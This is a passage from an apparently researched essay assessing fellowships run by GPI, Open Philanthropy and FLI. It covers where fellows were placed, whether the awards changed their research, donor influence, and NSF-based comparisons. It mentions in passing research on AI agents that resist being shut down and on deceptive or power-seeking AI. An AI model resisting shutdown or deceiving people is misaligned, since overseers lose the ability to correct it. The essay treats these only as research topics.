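Economists and philosophers leave academia for different reasons. Economists with doctorates can go to central banks, governments, consultancies or technology companies, often for more money than a university would pay, so those who leave may have turned down several academic offers. Very few employers outside universities specifically want a philosophy PhD, and permanent academic posts are scarce, so a philosopher who leaves may not have had an academic offer at all. If the same share of fellows stayed in academia in both fields, the result would therefore be more impressive in philosophy.

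AI companies have started to change this for both subjects. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that they have been hiring from departments of philosophy, economics and public policy. Between May and late July, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, to work on AI's effects on jobs. (The Virginia professor is probably someone more senior than Halperin, who was due to start there, since Tiku describes all three as top professors.) A fellow who studies growth and AI now has better-paid alternatives to academia than in 2019, so fewer economists may stay even if the fellowship works as intended.

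A proper comparison would use placement rates from each fellow's department in the year they graduated, but this count does not include those rates. National averages would be misleading because the nine fellows studied at places like Oxford, Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Rutgers, whose graduates get better placements than most.

Nine people are too few to settle much, even with perfect figures. If half of comparable students ended up in academic posts, six or more out of nine would do so by chance about 25% of the time. If only 30% did, it would happen about 3% of the time. So the result is mild evidence against a very low underlying rate, and is consistent with almost any rate from a third upwards. These calculations also treat the nine as a random sample, which they aren't.

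Six is also a generous count because it relies on a broad definition of an academic post. Kosonen and Hitzig hold fixed-term fellowships, which placement studies normally count separately from permanent or tenure-track jobs. Three of the nine fellows (Wilkinson, Jabarian and Halperin) have, or were due to start, the kind of post that can lead to a permanent career, and Grodeck may be a fourth.

### GPI's scholars and research assistants

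Elliott Thornley, Toby Newberry, Emily Oehlsen and Michael Wulfsohn held GPI's doctoral scholarships at Oxford. They are not in the count above.

Thornley's career is the best documented. He did his doctorate in philosophy from 2019 to 2022 under GPI researchers Hilary Greaves and Teru Thomas. According to the University of Oxford, he then spent part of 2023 as a philosophy fellow at Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety before returning to GPI as a postdoc that year. His early papers were about population ethics, but he later turned to the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI agent that is useful but won't resist being switched off.

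His move shows how hard it is to credit any one programme. GPI funded his training and then employed him, but he started publishing on shutdown only after his time at the Center for AI Safety. GPI's own philosophers were also moving towards AI in those years. Any of these could have prompted his move, as could the release of much better language models.

Nobody looked up the other three scholars for this count. Newberry wrote two reports for GPI in 2021, on detecting asteroids and on how many lives the future could hold. Oehlsen is probably the person who, with Berger, defended Open Philanthropy's record on AI in 2025. If so, GPI helped train someone who later helped run the field's largest funder, which would matter more than most faculty appointments.

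GPI's predoctoral research assistants have a longer list of results. The Global Priorities Institute names 14 placements:

- Nine were in the United States: two at Chicago, two at MIT (one of them at its business school, Sloan), and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown and Columbia.
- Five were in Europe: two at the London School of Economics and one each at Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich.

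Economists would recognise this as an excellent list, since admission to a top doctoral programme strongly affects someone's later chances of a faculty job. But it records where the assistants went next, presumably to do PhDs, not where their careers led. Someone who began a six-year doctorate in 2022 won't finish until 2028. The list may also leave out people who took other jobs, since GPI doesn't give the total number of alumni. It doesn't name them either, so nobody can check whether those 14 still work on anything related to global priorities.

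Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt had been a predoctoral fellow at GPI and was a PhD student at Georgetown when he joined the 2022 class of Global Priorities Fellows. He is probably the Georgetown placement. His interests by then were macroeconomics and political economy, which could lead him towards GPI's questions or well away from them. The fellowship let the community keep in touch with him at little expense while he decided.

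### After the employer closed

GPI had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021. Many were postdocs, who would have needed another job within a few years even if GPI had survived. When it closed in July 2025, some people may have lost a job sooner than they expected, and everyone in the field lost a place to apply to.

There is little evidence about the people who were at GPI when it closed. Seven postdocs joined between autumn 2020 and January 2022: Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick in economics, and Jacob Barrett, David Thorstad, Wilkinson, Bales and Williamson in philosophy. Current posts are known for two of them, Wilkinson and Thorstad, who are both on university faculties. Thorstad left GPI in 2023, two years before it closed, and is an assistant professor at Vanderbilt, according to MINT Lab's *David Thorstad*.

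Wilkinson is the only former postdoc traced past the closure, and he may have accepted the job in Perth before he knew that GPI would shut. The other five of the seven haven't been looked up, and neither has Thornley's current post. People who moved straight into a faculty job are easier to find than people who spent a year applying, so two successes out of two are only weak evidence of how the others fared.

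Former GPI philosophers can clearly get ordinary faculty jobs, though. Christian Tarsney, another who left before the end, is an assistant professor at Toronto, according to Foresight Institute's *Christian Tarsney*. He works on tiny probabilities, population ethics, and how to define deception and power-seeking in AI agents. Thorstad is best known for arguing that longtermists overstate their case. Philosophy departments were evidently willing to hire people for publishing well on these topics, whichever side they took. This eases the worry that working on unusual questions would make junior researchers unemployable, at least those good enough to win a GPI postdoc.

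In between, a handful of sympathetic employers hired them. Tarsney and Kosonen both worked at the Population Wellbeing Initiative in Texas, and Kosonen then joined a project on catastrophic risk in Stockholm. These jobs gave them time to publish before they had to compete with philosophers working on more familiar subjects. Now that GPI has closed, new graduates have fewer such jobs to apply for.

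The fellows most exposed to GPI's closure are the youngest members of the 2022 class. Karri Heikkinen, for example, was about to start a philosophy PhD at University College London on longtermism and justice between generations. Someone who began in 2022 would typically finish around 2026, a year after the closure, so Heikkinen can't go straight from a thesis on longtermism to a job at GPI, as Wilkinson could.

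## Did the fellowships shape what was researched?

Few fellows seem to have changed subject after winning an award. Eight of the 51 listed Global Priorities Fellows have papers on GPI's final publication list, and seven of the eight were already working on similar questions when the Forethought Foundation published their profiles. Members of the first Open Phil class have also mostly continued the research they were doing in 2018. The funders may have influenced the field more by choosing whom to support than by changing what those people studied.

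### Four fellows before and after

A fellow's profile from around the time of selection gives a rough idea of what they worked on before the fellowship, and later papers or job descriptions show what they worked on afterwards. Some fellows already worked on longtermist topics and continued, some moved towards them, some moved away, and some never worked on anything close to them. The comparison is least reliable for the 2019 global priorities class, because the Forethought Foundation may have written those profiles when the fellows returned for a second year. A fellow who moved towards longtermist topics during the first year would then seem to have worked on them from the start.

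Wilkinson was already working on infinite ethics and continued to do so. According to his Forethought Foundation profile, he was studying moral decisions in an infinite and chaotic universe, including what such a universe would mean for longtermism. He has since written or co-written ten of the papers on GPI's list. Three have infinity in their titles, including "Longtermism in an Infinite World", which he wrote with Christian Tarsney.

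His other papers are mostly about risk and tiny probabilities. "In Defence of Fanaticism" (*Ethics*, 2022) is about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a modest benefit that is certain. This is a small change of emphasis. Infinite universes and tiny probabilities both cause problems for anyone who chooses by expected value, so a philosopher who starts with one will naturally reach the other. He also worked at GPI from August 2021, with colleagues who studied these problems. His papers are therefore weak evidence that the fellowship changed his direction.

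Leora Sung is the best candidate for a fellow whose research moved towards longtermism. When she joined the 2022 class, her thesis was on an old debate in moral philosophy about whether we should save the larger group when we can't save everyone, and she was looking for arguments that don't rely on adding up people's welfare. In 2024 the journal *Mind* published her "Time Bias and Altruism". Time bias means caring more about what happens at some times than at others, for example more about next year than about fifty years from now, so the paper is closer to longtermist questions than her thesis was.

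But her profile already listed moral uncertainty and the philosophical foundations of effective altruism among her interests. Philosophy journals can take years to accept a paper, so she may have drafted hers before she won the award. A single paper outside the thesis is also a much smaller change than a new research programme.

Danny Bressler moved partly away from research on global risks. Between 2019 and his job search in 2024–25, he dropped conflict and dual-use technologies from his stated interests and gave more prominence to environmental economics. The job market may explain this better than any loss of interest, since economics departments advertise posts in environmental economics but hardly any in the economics of catastrophe. A fellowship is supposed to prevent this drift towards established questions, but £5,000 a year is a small incentive when a whole career is at stake. The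 award might still have slowed the drift, since he kept some work on global risks.

Urte Laukaityte, from the 2022 class, never worked close to GPI's subject. The Forethought Foundation described her as working on the philosophy of psychiatry and on mental health, with interests in personalised medicine and possible placebo treatments. GPI's list has nothing by her. This classification is provisional, because nobody traced her later papers for this comparison. It also depends on how broadly the subject is defined, since work on global mental health is a serious candidate for the best way to do good, but GPI concentrated on the long-term future.

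Fellows like Laukaityte have the most room to change topic, so an award that introduced newcomers to the field would affect them most. Those effects are also the hardest to find. GPI lists Wilkinson's papers because he worked there, but a philosopher of psychiatry who wrote one chapter on future generations might publish it anywhere.

### What changed between the Open Phil classes

One of the seven profiles in Open Philanthropy's 2018 announcement mentions alignment, safety or human values. That fellow, Felix Berkenkamp, wanted robots to learn safely in the real world but didn't present this as work on catastrophic risk. In 2022, seven of the 11 profiles clearly mention at least one of these topics, and two more are borderline. Adam Gleave worked on value learning (getting an AI system to infer what people want), and Qian Huang wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning. The share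 rose from 14% to 64%, or to 82% with the borderline cases.

The classes are small, so the difference could be due to chance. If fellows in both classes had been equally likely to mention these subjects, the 2018 class would have had at most one of the eight mentions about 6% of the time. Without the five fellows whose cost FLI shared, one of the seven fellows in the 2018 class mentioned these subjects, compared with two of the remaining six in the other class. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 44% of the time. Most of the evidence for a change therefore comes from fellows whom another funder had also chosen for their interest in existential safety.

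The award money can't directly explain the rise, because Open Philanthropy published the profiles when it announced each class, before the new fellows had spent a year with the money and the other fellows. The profiles show whom Open Philanthropy chose, and its choices depended on who applied.

Part of the rise may be a change in vocabulary. In her 2022 profile, Zhijing Jin connected her work on making language models robust and explainable to "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained model has adopted the goal its designers intended. Few machine learning students would have used the term in 2018. Maksym Andriushchenko, also in the 2022 class, said only that he wanted to make learning algorithms reliable and robust to adversaries, which is nearly the same goal Aditi Raghunathan described in 2018. Neither Andriushchenko nor Raghunathan is included in the count, but either could have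 been if they had added a sentence about alignment.

The fellowship could have influenced research indirectly. A prestigious award for students who care about AI's long-term impacts makes the subject look respectable to undergraduates, and some may have taken it up as a result. Much of this influence would be on people who never won. But the award also gives applicants a reason to write about long-term impacts whether or not they plan to work on them, and the profiles would look the same in either case.

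The fellows' later work is a better test of the fellowships' influence than the profiles are. Five of the seven members of the 2018 class were still working on much the same subjects, according to their most recent profiles. Michael Janner wanted to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines, and went on to work on ChatGPT. Chris Maddison has probably moved furthest, from mathematical tools for fitting large models to how the structure of data affects what AI systems can do, but he hasn't moved towards research on risk.

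None of the seven has clearly moved towards work on catastrophic risk. But this finding comes from comparing short self-descriptions, which would miss a thesis chapter or a side project. Nobody compared the AI fellows' theses and papers with their profiles for this count.

FLI's fellows were even closer to longtermist research before their fellowships. Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld co-wrote "The Evidentialist's Wager", a 2021 paper on how to act when unsure which theory of rational choice is right. Their co-authors included William MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermist philosophers, who founded the Forethought Foundation. FLI chose Treutlein in 2022 and Oesterheld in 2023, after the paper was published.

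### Fellows on GPI's publication list

When it closed, the Global Priorities Institute published a list of research by its staff, its affiliates and outsiders who had contributed to its working paper series. Eight of the 51 listed fellows (16%) appear on it.

| Fellow | Class | Interests in the profile | Work on GPI's list | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hayden Wilkinson | 2019 | Longtermism in an infinite universe | Ten papers on infinity, risk and tiny probabilities | Stayed |
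| Philip Trammell | 2019 | Philanthropic trusts that grow for centuries | Five papers on patient giving, ethical consumption, growth and AI | Stayed |
| Petra Kosonen | 2019 | Population ethics and decision theory | One on tiny probabilities and the far future | Stayed |
| Tyler John | 2019 | Votes for future generations | One on longtermist reform of institutions | Stayed |
| Karri Heikkinen | 2022 | Longtermism and adding up benefits across people | One on a challenge to strong longtermism | Stayed |
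| Harry Lloyd | 2022 | The ethics of discounting the future | One on discounting the future | Stayed |
| David Rhys Bernard | 2022 | Cause and effect, and long-term forecasting | One on estimating long-term effects | Stayed |
| Leora Sung | 2022 | Saving the greater number | One on time bias and altruism | Perhaps moved towards |

Maximilian Maier, a psychologist in the 2022 class, may be a ninth. GPI gives only surnames, and a Maier co-wrote a 2024 paper on how much children value animals. A Vyas and a Ho also appear, but they are probably not the fellows Gautam Vyas and Lisa Ho, since their papers are about population projections and AI shutdown.

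Wilkinson and Trammell account for 15 of the 21 papers, and the other six fellows have one each. GPI employed Wilkinson and made Trammell an affiliate, so their papers would be on the list even if they had not held the fellowship.

Philosophers (six of 19) are much better represented than economists (two of 29). GPI built up its philosophy research first, which probably explains part of the gap. Longtermist questions also fit more easily into a philosophy thesis than an economics one, which usually needs data or a model that other economists will recognise as a contribution.

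Lloyd's paper is from 2021, the year before he joined the fellowship, so the award can't have caused it. Heikkinen's is from 2022 and could easily have been under way when the award began. In these cases GPI or the Forethought Foundation seems to have found students who were already writing the kind of papers it wanted.

The award may have affected whom fellows worked with more than what they studied. In 2020 John and MacAskill published "Longtermist Institutional Reform", on the theme of John's dissertation. Bernard wrote his paper with two GPI researchers. John and Bernard were already interested in their subjects, but at Rutgers and the Paris School of Economics they might not otherwise have found co-authors at Oxford. But other meetings could have led to the same collaborations.

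A fellow's absence from the list is poor evidence that they stopped working on GPI's topics. The list excludes papers that fellows published elsewhere without going through GPI's series, which is the normal route for an economist looking for a job. Basil Halperin isn't on the list, though he works on growth and AI, which was on GPI's agenda. The headings for animal welfare and effective giving have no papers under them. This is probably a formatting fault, because GPI counted both among the topics it had published on. Zach Freitas-Groff and Ben Grodeck have worked on those topics, so they could be missing for that reason alone.

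In its report on 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) counted eight "highly mission-relevant" working papers by outside authors, one more than its own researchers produced. It wrote that several of these were "a fairly direct result of interactions" with GPI, for example during a visit. This is the most direct evidence that the wider programme changed what people wrote, but GPI was judging its own success and didn't say which papers it meant or how many there were. Lloyd's paper could be one of them, in which case the contact that led to it came before his fellowship.

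The count of eight papers is hard to interpret without knowing how many people GPI had reached. In 2021, 26 early-career researchers spent four weeks on its online summer programme, and 179 outside economists and philosophers attended its workshops. GPI relied on counting papers because there were no agreed measures, and its counts also did not measure the papers' quality or importance, or whether anyone had cited them.

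Inviting academics to write about longtermism may have been the most effective way to change what they wrote. By late 2021, GPI had collected commitments for 33 chapters of an Oxford University Press book on longtermism, 29 of them from outsiders. An invitation costs much less than a fellowship, and an established philosopher can accept it without changing careers. But someone who writes one chapter may never return to the subject.

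### The price of a new topic

Economists have directly studied how much money it takes to change a scientist's topic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and sometimes sets money aside for applications on a particular topic. Myers measured how similar each of these calls for applications was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money it offered, to see whether scientists would move further from their usual subjects for more money.

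Fellowships mostly wouldn't change what scientists research. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that whether a scientist applied for NIH funding depended far more on how similar their existing work was to the topic than on the money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, so even scientists whose work was fairly close to the topic responded much less than those already doing almost exactly what the NIH wanted.

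Myers also estimated a model in which scientists take account of their competitors. A simple comparison of budgets and applications could mislead, because a large pot of money is less attractive if many others will apply for it. According to the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that the usual funds were about $333,000 a year. In the abstract of the published version, Myers gives no dollar figure and writes only that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money.

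An Open Phil fellowship was worth about $50,000 a year before tuition, a twentieth of the extra million. But the NIH pays for laboratories with staff and equipment, while a fellowship pays for one person, so the difference in dollars doesn't show that the fellowship was too small to influence what was researched.

The proportional increase may be more useful to consider. A $40,000 stipend gives a student whose department already pays $35,000 a 14% increase, far less than a fourfold one. A student with no other funding gains the full $40,000, but the main effect may be on whether they do a PhD rather than on its topic.

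Students should find it easier to change subject than established scientists do. A professor who switches gives up years of expertise and perhaps a laboratory, though philosophers need no equipment at any stage. A first-year student has little to give up. This supports FLI's decision to look for applicants before they had started a PhD. It is less encouraging for Open Philanthropy, because 35 of its 41 fellows had already started theirs. The same flexibility makes it easy for a student who took up AI safety for a fellowship to drop it for a job.

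Myers's findings on who applies probably apply to fellowships better than his price estimates do. If researchers respond mainly to funding calls that match their existing work, a fellowship for AI existential safety will mostly attract students who already want to work on it. The profiles of FLI's fellows suggest this is what happened. Open Philanthropy didn't tie its funding to a topic, so its fellows didn't have the incentive that Myers studied.

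Myers also found that more productive scientists sought targeted grants, which might more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. A funder could therefore get good value from a targeted award without changing many people's research direction, if the award lets the right people do more of what they already wanted to do.

### Do a few donors choose the questions?

A funder can change what a field studies by deciding who stays in it, even if nobody changes topic. If ten philosophers finish their PhDs, two of them on longtermism, and universities hire three without regard to topic, on average a fifth of those who stay will be longtermists. If a donor also pays for two extra posts and gives both to the longtermists, two of the five who stay (40%) will be longtermists.

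*When is philosophy worth funding*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that research institutes use postdocs to give "aligned" researchers another chance at a permanent job. The author also assumes that institutes expect the work they support to be relevant to their mission. Using postdocs this way is sensible if the donor is right about which questions matter, but anyone who thinks the donor is wrong will see it as a way to fill a subject with people who agree with the donor.

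In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that the whole study of existential risk faces a similar danger. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that using technology to go beyond human biology is valuable. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. On the techno-utopian approach, humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe without anyone dying, for instance if technology permanently stops advancing.

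They argue that depending on one unusual outlook is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right, especially if the researchers advise governments. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes total utilitarianism. They don't argue that the outlook must be false because few people hold it.

Cremer and Kemp cite who funds the field as evidence of donors' influence. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it on existential risk) and more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. FLI started with $10 million from Elon Musk, before the Buterin money came. Wealthy donors also sat on advisory boards. Most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and 27 of the 41 Open Phil fellows were at Oxford,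 Berkeley or Stanford. But those universities are also among the best places to study machine learning.

In *Democratising Risk*, a later version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further and say the approach fits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

This shows that both money and ideas were concentrated, but not that the money caused the concentration of ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the founding papers of the approach in 2002 and 2003, more than a decade before Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk. More likely, donors found the ideas attractive and then paid people who already held them. Cremer and Kemp themselves describe the outlook as resonating with funders. Their evidence that alternatives struggled is also weak. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, against 24 for one paper with a different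 framework, but that paper was published in 2018, only three years before the count.

That order of events doesn't rule out donor influence. A donor who multiplies the budget of a small existing group of like-minded researchers can make their outlook dominant without telling anyone what to write.

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give a broader account of how the field keeps going. They argue that online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions reinforce one another. Forum members persuade newcomers that AI is dangerous, careers advisers point the newcomers to jobs, and the research they produce gives forum members more to discuss. Ahmed and colleagues also think large donations helped the community grow, including those from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed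 in 2022.

Their opening example, an imagined computer science student, fits the fellows' profiles well. The student joins a reading group, finds the forums and chooses a career, all without receiving a grant. If that is typical, the community forms people's interests before they receive a fellowship. Critics worried about a single way of thinking should then examine student groups and websites at least as closely as stipends.

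Interviews in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) suggest that arguments can matter more than money. One computer science student at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics and the welfare of future people.

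A computer science professor told them that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students. In his case, ordinary research funding narrowed the choice of questions, which complicates the complaint about donors. A donor who pays for an unpopular subject makes universities as a whole more varied, even if everyone the donor pays thinks alike. Cremer and Kemp could accept this and still object to the lack of variety within the study of existential risk.

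In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast introduction (Hendrix 2024), Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, a student who turns down a philanthropic fellowship for a company grant is no freer in what they can say.

The fellowships favoured some kinds of question over others. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a handbook chapter, finds that donors in this area concentrate unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems. A student who thought the main danger from AI lay in who controls it had few places to apply. Open Philanthropy chose only machine learning researchers for its fellowship, and FLI has had just five governance fellows, who make up 8% of the 62 people across the two funders' programmes.

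### An open mandate and a critic on the staff

Open Philanthropy can answer the criticism by pointing to its broad mandate, and the fellows' later work supports this defence. Brown and Janner went on to make AI more capable, and Gauthier went to a neuroscience laboratory, which we would not expect if a donor were steering them towards research on catastrophic risk. The fellows also stayed in university research groups, with supervisors and reviewers from outside the effective altruism community. This gave them some protection from the problem described in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which argues that the field lost some of academia's strengths by building its own intellectual world.

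Even with an open mandate, selection still influences what gets researched. Interest in AI's long-term impacts was one of the criteria, so a brilliant student who saw no point in studying them was unlikely to win a fellowship.

Fellows may also think about their next grant. Open Philanthropy later funded Raghunathan as a professor, and the field has so few donors that a young researcher has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. None of the evidence about the fellows shows that anyone held back a criticism for this reason. But criticism that was held back would not appear in published papers, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

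The fellowship was a small part of Open Philanthropy's influence. Its first four classes cost about $6.9 million, or 3.5% of the $196 million Open Philanthropy had given for AI risks by December 2021. If Open Philanthropy's money narrowed the field, most of the narrowing happened through other grants, whose terms might have been less open. The fellowship's mandate is a good answer to concerns that the fellowship itself narrowed research, but it is little help in judging the other grants.

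The defence of GPI rests mainly on David Thorstad, who was a postdoc there from July 2020 to August 2023, according to his CV. In that time he wrote "The Scope of Longtermism", which GPI published as a working paper in 2021, and "High Risk, Low Reward", which appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023.

One of his arguments is that preventing extinction this century is worth much less than longtermists think, because humanity would still face other dangers later. A simplified calculation shows the force of this. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth one unit, and that the chance of extinction is one in six in every century. The expected value of the future is then five units:

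5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

Removing all the risk from this century, but none from later ones, raises the total to six:

1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + … = 6

The gain is one century's worth of value, and it would be the same if the risk were one in a hundred. To conclude that the gain is astronomical, a longtermist must also believe that the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Many longtermists believe this because they think we live in an unusually dangerous period, but Thorstad argues that they need to defend that belief.

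These papers question the central case for GPI's main subject. GPI paid him while he wrote them, put them on its final list and had him co-edit its book on longtermism, which an institute that punished dissent wouldn't have done. Heikkinen's paper is a smaller example, this time by a fellow. It takes up the view that many small benefits to different people can't add up to outweigh a great harm to one person, which threatens arguments that rely on tiny chances of helping vast numbers of people.

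However, Thorstad and Heikkinen work on the same questions as longtermists and disagree about the answers. A philosopher who calculates the value of preventing extinction and gets a low figure is still doing the kind of research GPI set out to support. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to ask different questions. They proposed separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of the far future, borrowing methods from other kinds of risk assessment, and letting the public deliberate about which risks to accept. For 2022, GPI planned closer contact with people making practical decisions in effective altruism, with the aim of "steering GPI research" towards the community's concerns. GPI said this would help it avoid becoming irrelevant, but it also meant that one community had a special say in the agenda.

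Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, praised GPI for employing Thorstad but worried that soliciting criticism is pointless if people mostly ignore it. Trammell, a former Global Priorities Fellow, replied that longtermists had refuted Thorstad's important arguments before he made them. His main example was asteroid monitoring. If monitoring does more good in the long run than the best conventional charity does in the short run, then anyone deciding where to give a dollar has a longtermist option, however rare such options are elsewhere.

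Others in the discussion objected that Thorstad had already accepted asteroids as a special case, and that longtermists mostly give their money to AI safety, where the effects are far harder to predict. If the estimate for asteroids is right, Trammell's argument does count against the claim that longtermism rarely applies to a donor's choices. But it doesn't justify the AI grants, which he said he wasn't trying to defend. The exchange shows that a fellow and a critic's readers could argue in detail and in public, although it took place four years after GPI published the working paper.

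Thorstad still thinks donors have too much influence. In *Billionaire philanthropy part 7* (November 2024), he argued that philanthropists tend to favour the views and methods that made them successful in business, even when they move into very different areas. He also suggested they find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich.

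## Would the fellows have done the same work without the award?

Many fellows would probably have done the same work without the award. Most Open Phil AI fellows already had a doctoral place and a research subject when they won, and few have clearly changed subject since. But nobody can reliably estimate how many would have, because searches found no comparison by any of these funders between its fellows and rejected applicants. The best evidence comes from much larger American government programmes, where the effects range from small to very large, depending partly on what came with the money.

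### Strong candidates with other funding

Open Philanthropy selected fellows for their academic excellence and interest in AI's long-term impacts, so some of them would have become professors or worked on AI risk even if the award had no effect.

Few fellows would have had to give up their doctorates without the award. Most had already started their PhDs, so they had some way of paying for them. Global priorities fellows with other awards, such as Wilkinson's Fulbright scholarship or Freitas-Groff's support from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), would probably still have written their theses.

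Open Philanthropy shared five 2022 fellows with FLI. If either funder had turned them down, the other would presumably have paid the full cost, so neither funder alone made much difference to these five, even if the two together made a large one. If both funders claimed full credit, they would count the same five people twice.

### What a stipend and a few colleagues can change

The best reply to all this is that a student with a funded place may still not be free to choose a topic. Suppose a student's supervisor pays her from a robotics grant. She would finish her PhD with or without a fellowship, but with her own $40,000 a year she could spend two years studying whether language models deceive people. Her university, degree and job title might be the same either way.

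Some winners of the NSF's graduate fellowship describe this kind of freedom. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) surveyed a random sample of winners, runners-up and their supervisors. One winner called the award "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions". Another used it for riskier research and thought it had helped them get a faculty job. Of the respondents, 63% mentioned benefits, 31% were neutral and 7% mentioned drawbacks.

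A supervisor in the same survey said that a student's fellowship was a chance to take the supervisor's own research in a new direction. If an Open Phil fellow's supervisor changed direction in this way, a count of where the fellows went would not show it, even though the supervisor might go on to train several more students in the new area.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that the NSF award raised students' chance of publishing with their supervisor by about four percentage points, so it didn't usually pull them away from their supervisors. The supervisors may have been happy to follow their students' ideas, or the students may have used the extra time to do more of what the supervisor wanted. A funder that wanted new questions would benefit only in the first case.

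Having a cohort can also affect whether fellows continue the work, since a student with nobody to discuss AI risk with may drop the subject. One NSF fellow, whose department hadn't supported the proposal, said there was no networking among the winners and it "felt isolating". Meetings with other fellows could help someone in that position, but they would matter least at Berkeley and Stanford, where more than half of the Open Phil fellows were and it was relatively easy to find others interested in AI risk.

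I found no account by an Open Phil, FLI or Global Priorities fellow of what they would have done without the award. The argument that freedom and company made a difference is plausible, and people in a similar programme support it, but it lacks direct evidence from these fellows.

### Fellows against near misses

Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost can show whether the award changed what fellows worked on. In 2021 Open Philanthropy chose five fellows from 397 applicants. The applicants it ranked sixth to fifteenth were probably almost as good as the winners and almost as interested in AI's long-term impacts. If the winners are now much more likely to work on AI risk than those ten, the award is the most likely reason.

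Economists call the formal version of this comparison a regression discontinuity. Reviewers score every applicant, and everyone above a cutoff gets the money. The researcher looks for a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff. Ability and interest should rise smoothly with the score, so they can't easily explain a jump.

Outsiders can't do this for the three programmes because they don't know who the rejected applicants were. They have been able to study the NSF's fellowship because the NSF publishes the names of its runners-up, who receive an "honourable mention". The funders of the three programmes could do the work themselves in a few weeks by looking up their near misses on public web pages and publishing only the totals.

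The result would still be rough. Open Philanthropy could compare its 41 fellows with 41 near misses, but if 35% of the near misses did risk-relevant work, about 65% of the fellows would have to do so for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. FLI has had only 17 technical PhD fellows, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Some near misses may also have won other grants for AI safety, perhaps from the same funder, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it was.

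The comparison would also miss any effect of applying, because both groups applied. One of the NSF's runners-up said that writing the application helped clarify their research interests. If writing about AI's long-term impacts drew 1% of the roughly 1,130 applicants for Open Philanthropy's first four classes into the field, it would have brought in about 11 people, possibly more than the money did.

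Finally, the answer would apply best to applicants near the cutoff for winning the award. Noam Brown, with his record in poker AI, was probably well above it and had less to gain from the award than someone who barely won.

### The NSF's graduate fellowship

The NSF's fellowship is the closest large equivalent to Open Philanthropy's. It pays a stipend and contributes to fees for three years, and students can use it at any accredited American university. In *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)*, Le and Bartolone (2015) compared the fellows with a national sample of people with doctorates and with applicants who received honourable mentions.

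| Outcome | Comparison group | NSF fellows | Comparison group's share | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working in higher education | National sample | 59.8% | 49.7% | 10.1 |
| Working in higher education | Honourable mentions | 54.8% | 50.7% | 4.1 |
| Doing research and development | National sample | 81.4% | 64.9% | 16.5 |
| Doing research and development | Honourable mentions | 68.6% | 66.4% | 2.2 |

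The fellows look far more exceptional next to the national sample than next to people who nearly won. The 2.2-point gap between fellows and near-winners isn't statistically significant. (The fellows' figures differ between the two comparisons because the national one covers only people who finished a PhD, while the other includes those who left without one.) Anyone who compared Open Phil fellows with ordinary machine learning graduates would probably make the same mistake of crediting the award with advantages the fellows already had.

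Even honourable mentions aren't a perfect match for the fellows. *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014) reports that reviewers sorted the best applicants into two quality groups. Fellows came from both groups, but honourable mentions came only from the second. Within that second group, 57% of the fellows sampled for the evaluation's survey were women, against 37% of the honourable mentions. The evaluators therefore had to adjust their estimates for differences between fellows and honourable mentions.

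Graddy-Reed and colleagues matched the groups more closely. They looked for pairs of winners and honourable mentions from 1995 to 2005 in the same department, then matched on earlier publications, gender and several other characteristics. This left 1,836 winners and 1,842 honourable mentions, whose publications they followed for ten years after the award.

The award made students 2.5 percentage points more likely to finish their PhDs, 5.7 points more likely to take a postdoc as their first job, and 4.3 points more likely to start in some kind of academic research post. It had no detectable effect on whether they went straight into a tenure-track job, which 11% of each group did. Winners published about 11% more, with credit for each paper split among its authors, and other researchers cited their papers more often.

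These are real but modest effects. If they carried over to Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows, the award would have put about two extra people into academic research. It might have done less, because the NSF supports students who are just starting, while many Open Phil fellows were years into their PhDs.

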